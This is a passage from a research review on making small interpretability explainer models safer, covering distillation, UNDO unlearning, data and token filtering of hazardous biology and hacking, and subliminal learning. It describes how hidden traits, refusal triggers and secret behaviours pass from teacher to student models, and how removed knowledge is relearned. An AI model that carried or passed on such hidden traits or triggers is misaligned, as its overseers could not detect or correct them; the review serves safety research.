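The most direct way to build a narrow model would be to train it only on the skill it needs. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial puzzle to study when this works. Each input has 4 control bits and 64 task bits, and each control bit has its own set of four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to classify the number of ones in that set as odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do the same for the 16 bits in the four sets combined.

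A network that has learned the four small puzzles can easily learn the large one, since it only has to combine their answers. Of 40 networks trained on both the small and large puzzles, 27 learned the large one, typically within 200 million examples. Of 40 trained on the large puzzle alone, none had learned it after 2 billion.

Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and note that a self-driving car can learn to drive without a broad collection of text. Nobody has shown that describing features resembles the puzzle, but describing features does seem to depend on many simpler skills, because an explainer has to read code, foreign languages and scientific prose before it can identify what a set of texts has in common. A student that starts from random weights would probably need broad training in language before it could learn from feature descriptions.

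Another way to make a small specialist is pruning, which removes parts of a general model and then trains the remainder to recover the wanted skill. To classify handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy, pruned networks needed fewer neurons and less data than distilled ones. At predicting Python code, models pruned from Llama-3.2-1B did substantially better than new students distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, for a given size and amount of data. But the pruned models had a large head start, because they kept weights from Llama's pretraining while the students began with random ones.

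The head start is a drawback if the aim is to lose dangerous abilities. Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned language models could still do outside Python. Removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that mattered least for Python, which suggests the model does not store its Python skills in a separate place. The researchers did test an unwanted skill in the puzzle networks, and they could often recover some of it even after pruning as much as they could without losing the wanted skill.

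They got a cleaner result by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty on its weights:

R = Σ over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The penalty pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron toward zero together. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. They also tried the penalty on the language model, but measured only the model's performance on Python.

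### Identical answers, different weights

The strongest evidence for starting with new weights comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained a bilingual model to imitate an English-only model, which they call an oracle because it represents perfect removal of Korean. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly. Both models had 100 million parameters and had trained on a billion tokens of each language they saw.

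The researchers also trained a student with random weights to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. Its KL divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero, as the bilingual model's had. They then trained the oracle and the two models that imitated it on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates, and took the best result at each point as the attacker's result. The student with random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

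The arithmetic version of the experiment, with 300-million-parameter models, gave the same result. The unwanted skills were multiplication and division, and the wanted ones were addition and subtraction.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who wants to remove a capability usually has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues instead used a model unlearned by gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU. They then trained a randomly initialized student of the same size to match the unlearned model's probabilities, using forward KL.

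The student saw Korean text during this training but could learn very little Korean from the teacher. Maximum entropy unlearning had raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what it would be if the teacher gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability. The teacher's loss on English had barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99, so the student could still learn English from it.

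Students made this way relearned the removed skills much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The slowdown depended on the quality of the teacher's unlearning. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy, and the RMU student was less resistant to relearning than the maximum entropy student.

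The main advantage over filtering the training data is less labelling. Filtering means finding the unwanted material in the whole pretraining dataset, while the unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. But distilling into a randomly initialized model took as many training steps as the original pretraining.

To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation, so the student doesn't have to start from nothing. Each weight changes according to

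new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets the amount of damage and β sets the strength of the noise. If a weight is 0.08, its noise is −0.05, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is

0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.032 − 0.003 = 0.029

Most of the change here comes from shrinking the weight. The weight would stay at 0.08 if α were 0. If α and β were both 1, it would become −0.05 and nothing of the old model would remain.

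The damaged copy then trains on the unlearned model's probabilities until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills. Higher values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but also made the repair longer, while β mattered much less. An α of 0.2 helped with Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute that retraining takes.

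### UNDO on weapons-related knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, after removing the biology or cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether they had used RMU or maximum entropy to remove the knowledge.

The repaired models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, however, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to relearning. In the language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO had clearly beaten those methods. Lee and colleagues think that they trained Gemma for too short a time after the damage. More damage would have given more resistance, but they could not repair it:

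| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is no better than guessing. The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. In the Korean experiment, repairing a model with α at 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data, which for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,300 times the 300 million used here. The Gemma runs took about seven hours each on one H200 GPU, so a full repair might need around 16,000 GPU-hours. Few interpretability groups could afford that, though an AI company could. Nobody appears to have published such a run, so the explanation remains untested.

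*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that random damage moves a model's weights far from the original and can make the model appear resistant to relearning, even though it has also lost the abilities it was meant to keep. Gemma with α at 0.6 would be a clear example.

Other methods from 2026 aim to use less compute. *DUET* (2026) starts with a teacher that is prompted to refuse questions on a subject, and trains a student to refuse without the prompt. On questions about Harry Potter, an adversarial prompt raised the teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the 40.0 of a model without the refusal prompt, while the student's score stayed low. The attack did not change the student's weights, so this result doesn't show that the student would resist relearning. Xiao and colleagues' method also avoids the compute needed for a new student, and they tested it against relearning.

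### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Lee and colleagues' method works only if the teacher's outputs contain little information about what the developer wants to remove. That is hard to check, because a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

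1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which the original model chose cats 3.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose them 2.9% of the time, and a student of the teacher that preferred cats chose them 91.1% of the time.

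Cloud and colleagues found that this generally worked only when teacher and student started from the same model. The numbers reflect small shifts in the teacher's predictions, and those shifts depend on how its weights connect cats with numbers. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so training it to reproduce the shifts also moves it toward cats. In an unrelated model, the same numbers may have no connection with cats.

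Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M and its variants and counted how often a student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table's last column shows the median gain over matched controls among those successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
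|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was possible with number lists, but usually weak. When students learned from output probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. A teacher that prefers bears may give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability even in text that mentions no animals, and any student can learn from that. When the loss excluded animal names, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Size also mattered, since Pythia-160M acquired little from any larger Pythia model.

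The type of fine-tuning also strongly affects transfer. Nief and colleagues found the most transfer with medium-rank LoRA adapters and none when they trained all the weights, so they called the effect an artifact of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that smaller adapters almost always transferred more. With 25,800 number lists, a student chose cats 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence, because it transferred preferences in some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, and Feng, Springer and colleagues found that it mainly needs far more data to transfer them.

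### Knowledge, triggers and complex behaviour

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether knowledge passes from teacher to student in the same way as a simple trait like an animal preference. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science questions and had it write number lists, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on those lists. The student scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher had not trained on the science questions. On the harder GPQA test the difference was only 1.5 percentage points, or three questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

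Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary instructions refused at most 3% of requests with the trigger, while students trained on the teachers' word probabilities for the same instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. Checking the training text would not have revealed this difference, because it came from the probabilities the teachers gave to words they did not write.

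Distillation can transfer a useful skill while leaving most of a hidden trait behind. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics solutions and chat answers from a Qwen3 model that was better at mathematics and had a hidden favourite animal, after removing every answer that mentioned the animal. The student named that animal 34% of the time when trained on 16,000 different examples, but 2% of the time when trained on 1,000 examples repeated 16 times. It was equally good at mathematics in both cases. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that repetition leads the student to memorize particular wordings instead of absorbing the hidden signal.

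Rewriting the teacher's answers also removed most of the preference, but it reduced accuracy more. When the student model paraphrased each answer in one pass, the preference fell to 5% and accuracy in mathematics fell from 77% to 53%, partly because many of the paraphrases were much shorter than the originals.

Prasanna and colleagues ran a second experiment on the secret behaviours from AuditBench, which are more complex than a favourite animal. A student with the same base model as its teacher admitted to the teacher's behaviour in up to 65% of answers on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, the figure was 18%. The smaller model differs in both size and starting weights, so the experiment does not show which difference explains the lower rate.

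### What this means for an interpretability backbone

A student model keeps the knowledge it had before distillation. Transluce's explainer and the small agents that Kang and colleagues trained all started as pretrained models with knowledge of their own. A small open model that learns to explain from a frontier model will probably lack most of the frontier model's other abilities, but it is no safer than it was before.

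To get the benefit that Lee and colleagues found, a developer would have to unlearn the dangerous knowledge in a general model, distil the result into a student with new or heavily damaged weights, and only then train the student to explain features. That training should bring back less dangerous knowledge than it would in an ordinary unlearned model, because little would remain hidden in the weights. Descriptions of biology features could still teach the student some biology. Nobody appears to have built an explainer this way.

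Distillation suits an explainer that reads example texts much better than one that reads activations. Activation readers work well largely because they start as copies of their target models, and distilling into new weights would lose that advantage. Lightly damaging the original weights instead might preserve it, but would also preserve more of the knowledge that was meant to be removed.

The backbone could also inherit a bias from its teacher through subliminal learning. If the teacher tended to describe features related to deception as harmless, the student might do the same, even if the developer had removed every such description from the training data. The risk is greatest when the explainer and its teacher share a base model, particularly if the explainer is trained with a small adapter. If the teacher is also the model under study, the explainer could share the faults it is supposed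 to find.

A teacher from another model family reduces this risk if the student learns from written text. But UNDO needs the teacher's probabilities, and its student is a damaged copy of the teacher. Lee and colleagues ran relearning tests that would have detected removed knowledge returning by this route, but they did not test for inherited preferences or triggers. A developer would need to test for those separately, by comparing the student with one distilled from a teacher known to lack the trait. This requires knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds the same limitation in earlier defences and tries to overcome it.

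## Leaving knowledge out of training, and what an explainer then misses

Unlearning, with or without distillation afterwards, starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous subject. A developer training a model from scratch can instead leave the subject out of the training text, so later training has little knowledge to restore. However, an explainer built on such a model might be unable to describe features related to the subject.

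### Removing whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving out the biology knowledge that WMDP measures. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents on the subject and some without.

Their filter starts with a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version has no classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

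The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues used harder versions of the WMDP questions because always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the ordinary ones right. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored no better than chance.

The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text did not improve their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. This is encouraging for building an explainer, because explainer training involves a lot of harmless text.

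The attack took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, so compute would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

For an interpretability group, the main expense is pretraining. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one of these models took

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

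or roughly 16,000 hours on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. The activation oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours. A group could download the filtered models instead, but they are weaker than other open models of their size and have not been trained to follow instructions.

### Removing single tokens

Filtering out whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject from training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) aimed to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. Only about 23% of the documents in its training data contained no medical tokens. In the documents that its classifier flagged as medical, half the tokens were about something else.

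They therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but never trains to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. To measure the effect, they compared the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute that an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

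slowdown = compute for the filtered model / compute for an equally good ordinary model

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The trained token-removal model was as bad at medicine as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute, and it scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token removal made it slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

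To relearn medicine, the model needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn the subject from the few examples a filter misses. Filtering also has to start early, because waiting until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

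### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, lets the model train on everything but reserves some of its weights for the unwanted subject. What happens at each training step depends on the text's label:

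| Text | Weights used to read it | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units.

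The method tolerates missing labels because the reserved weights soon specialize, and unlabelled biology text then mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the language to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The model ended up knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the share that leaked into the other weights was

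965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With ordinary filtering, every token that the filter misses counts in full.

In the Wikipedia model, the researchers compared masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then trained each model on biology until it was as good as an unfiltered one:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
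|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Removing biology articles | 85 million |
| Removing related subjects too | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking resisted relearning as well as the stricter filter did. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than that filter, but less than the narrower one. It also made general training less efficient, by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the compute.

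One training run produces two models, the full one and a version without biology. Activation readers work best when they start as copies of their targets, and these two models share nearly all their weights, so a developer could study the full model with a reader built from the reduced one. The reader would probably still have trouble with activations that depend on the deleted weights. Shilov and colleagues did not test such a reader.

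### How a model without hacking data can still hack

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied filtering to a much larger model. Its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, includes a rare comparison of the same model with and without the filter. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data (used between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

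Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
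| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only a small part of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17

The most likely reason is that most of the work in this test is ordinary programming. To exploit a known flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow how data moves through it, write a program that triggers the flaw, and work out why the first few attempts crash. A good software engineer does the same when fixing a bug. Only some of the steps, such as getting around the system's built-in protections, require knowledge specific to attacks.

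Late filtering may be another reason. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which had already been through its own training, and Rathi and Radford found that filters work much less well when they start late. But K3's existing knowledge of security was enough to solve only a third of the tasks. (K3 also scored 32.2% on a separate UK-US test, where the top US models averaged 76.2%; Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.) The rise from 33.3% to 81.0% came from training without the security data that Moonshot had found. Some security data may have slipped through, but general skill probably explains most of the rise.

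Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. The released model is also excellent at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. If used in an interpretability agent, it could write the code for experiments, but it would be far from safe.

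### A feature that the explainer cannot name

Biology is easier to remove than hacking, but an explainer without it may miss what a feature responds to. For example, a feature in the target model might be active on diseases caused by spore-forming bacteria, which can survive for years in soil. The explainer reads three texts, about a farmer with anthrax, a rusty nail that led to tetanus, and botulism from home-canned beans. None of them mentions spores, so the explainer needs to know some biology to see what the diseases have in common.

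A model that has learned some microbiology can recognize what the three diseases have in common. If microbiology was left out of training, the model can still tell that the texts are about illness and copy out the names, but it can't connect the diseases.

Suppose a judge model now uses each description to sort ten new texts. Five activate the feature, and they are about anthrax, tetanus, botulism, gas gangrene and *C. difficile*, a common hospital infection. The other five do not activate it. The table shows how many of the ten a knowledgeable judge would sort correctly, depending on what those other five are about.

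| Description | Sport, tax and other unrelated subjects | Cholera, measles and other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| "Diseases" | 10 | 5 |
| "Anthrax, tetanus and botulism" | 8 | 8 |
| "Diseases caused by spore-forming bacteria" | 10 | 10 |

As with the deadline neuron, the vague description scores worse only when the test includes similar texts. Here, scoring also requires knowledge of which bacteria form spores. A judge without that knowledge could not match gas gangrene to the correct description, and might well score the list of names higher. A developer who used the same filtered model to write and score descriptions could therefore miss the problem.

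Such ignorance can be severe. When Rathi and Radford asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models how adults usually get botulism, the ordinary model correctly answered that it comes from contaminated food. The model trained with masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal described it as the formation of a larger cell.

A more systematic test used probes on the activations of 61-million-parameter models. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical papers from other text about as well as probes on an ordinary model, but they were much worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. An explainer with the same weakness would describe many different features as "medical text". The loss in real descriptions may be smaller, because these models are tiny and an explainer can also use the text it is given.

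### What the texts can supply

How much an explainer needs to know depends on the feature. For a neuron that responds to fragments such as "stab" and "CAB", the examples contain everything the explainer needs. They aren't enough for Goodfire's stop codons, because nothing in the strings shows what the codons do.

Many features fall between the two. Rathi and Radford found one in Gemma 2 whose description mentions research data related to Galafold. An explainer could copy that name from the examples without having learned what it means. It could suggest that the feature might also respond to other treatments for Fabry disease only if it had learned that Galafold is one.

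Rathi and Radford used such descriptions to build their filter. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the features of a sparse autoencoder, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After discarding features whose descriptions scored poorly, they used the remaining 600 to label medical tokens and train the filter's classifier. A filtered explainer might have recognized that a feature was medical, but it would have been a poor choice for distinguishing medicine from biology.

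A developer could put the missing facts in the explainer's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A short reference text on spore-forming bacteria might likewise let an explainer identify the feature in the example. But finding what several texts have in common is harder than finding one fact in an abstract, and someone would have to know which reference text to supply.

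The same method would let a malicious user supply the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using hazardous text in their prompts, but it would be a bad solution for an explainer because an explainer has to read the texts that activate a feature. Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when the model is working for trusted users. That would suit an explainer on a company's own servers, but not one that anyone can download.

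### Skills that interpretability shares with AI research

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Weapons-related biology fits the description of precise, rare knowledge well. Hacking fits it only partly, because much of hacking is programming, and the ability to do AI research hardly fits it.

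To test whether a direction in the target's activations represents deception, an interpretability agent might write code to collect activations, train a probe on them, choose a control, change the activations and check whether the target's answers change as predicted. Someone trying to build a more capable model also trains small models, chooses controls and removes components to see which ones matter, often with the same software libraries. Leike worried about this overlap in 2022.

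How much it matters depends on the job:

| Ability | Use in describing features | Use in running experiments | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology | Only for features about biology | Only when the target's task involves biology | Vague descriptions of some features |
| Hacking | Only for features about security | Reading and debugging code | Small for attack techniques, large if coding suffers |
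| AI research | Mainly for features about AI | Almost every step | Most of an agent's usefulness |

A model that only writes descriptions needs little research ability, so losing that ability would do limited harm. For an agent, filtering out research ability may not be worth trying, because good experimental habits appear in papers from every science. A filter that removed them all would also remove most of what makes the model useful. Selective gradient masking has the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide which texts teach research ability.

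Rathi and Radford point out that their filter removes text about a subject, but some of the training data that most influences an ability may never mention that subject. For AI research, that could include ordinary programming exercises and statistics lessons. They suggest estimating how much each example contributes to the unwanted ability and filtering on that basis. Such a filter would probably remove many of the examples that an interpretability agent needs most.

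A developer could still remove narrower knowledge, such as how to run training across thousands of chips. Most interpretability experiments don't require that knowledge. But anyone could put published papers on the subject in the prompt, and Kimi's results suggest that a model with strong general skills can do a lot without specialized training data.

Some filtering meant to make models safer would harm an explainer. Rathi and Radford mention removing text about alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave), as a possible way to make models less able to scheme. But the descriptions produced by Anthropic's autoencoders were useful evidence because they mentioned that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect it was being evaluated. An explainer trained without text about tests of AI systems might describe the same activations as being about school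 exams.
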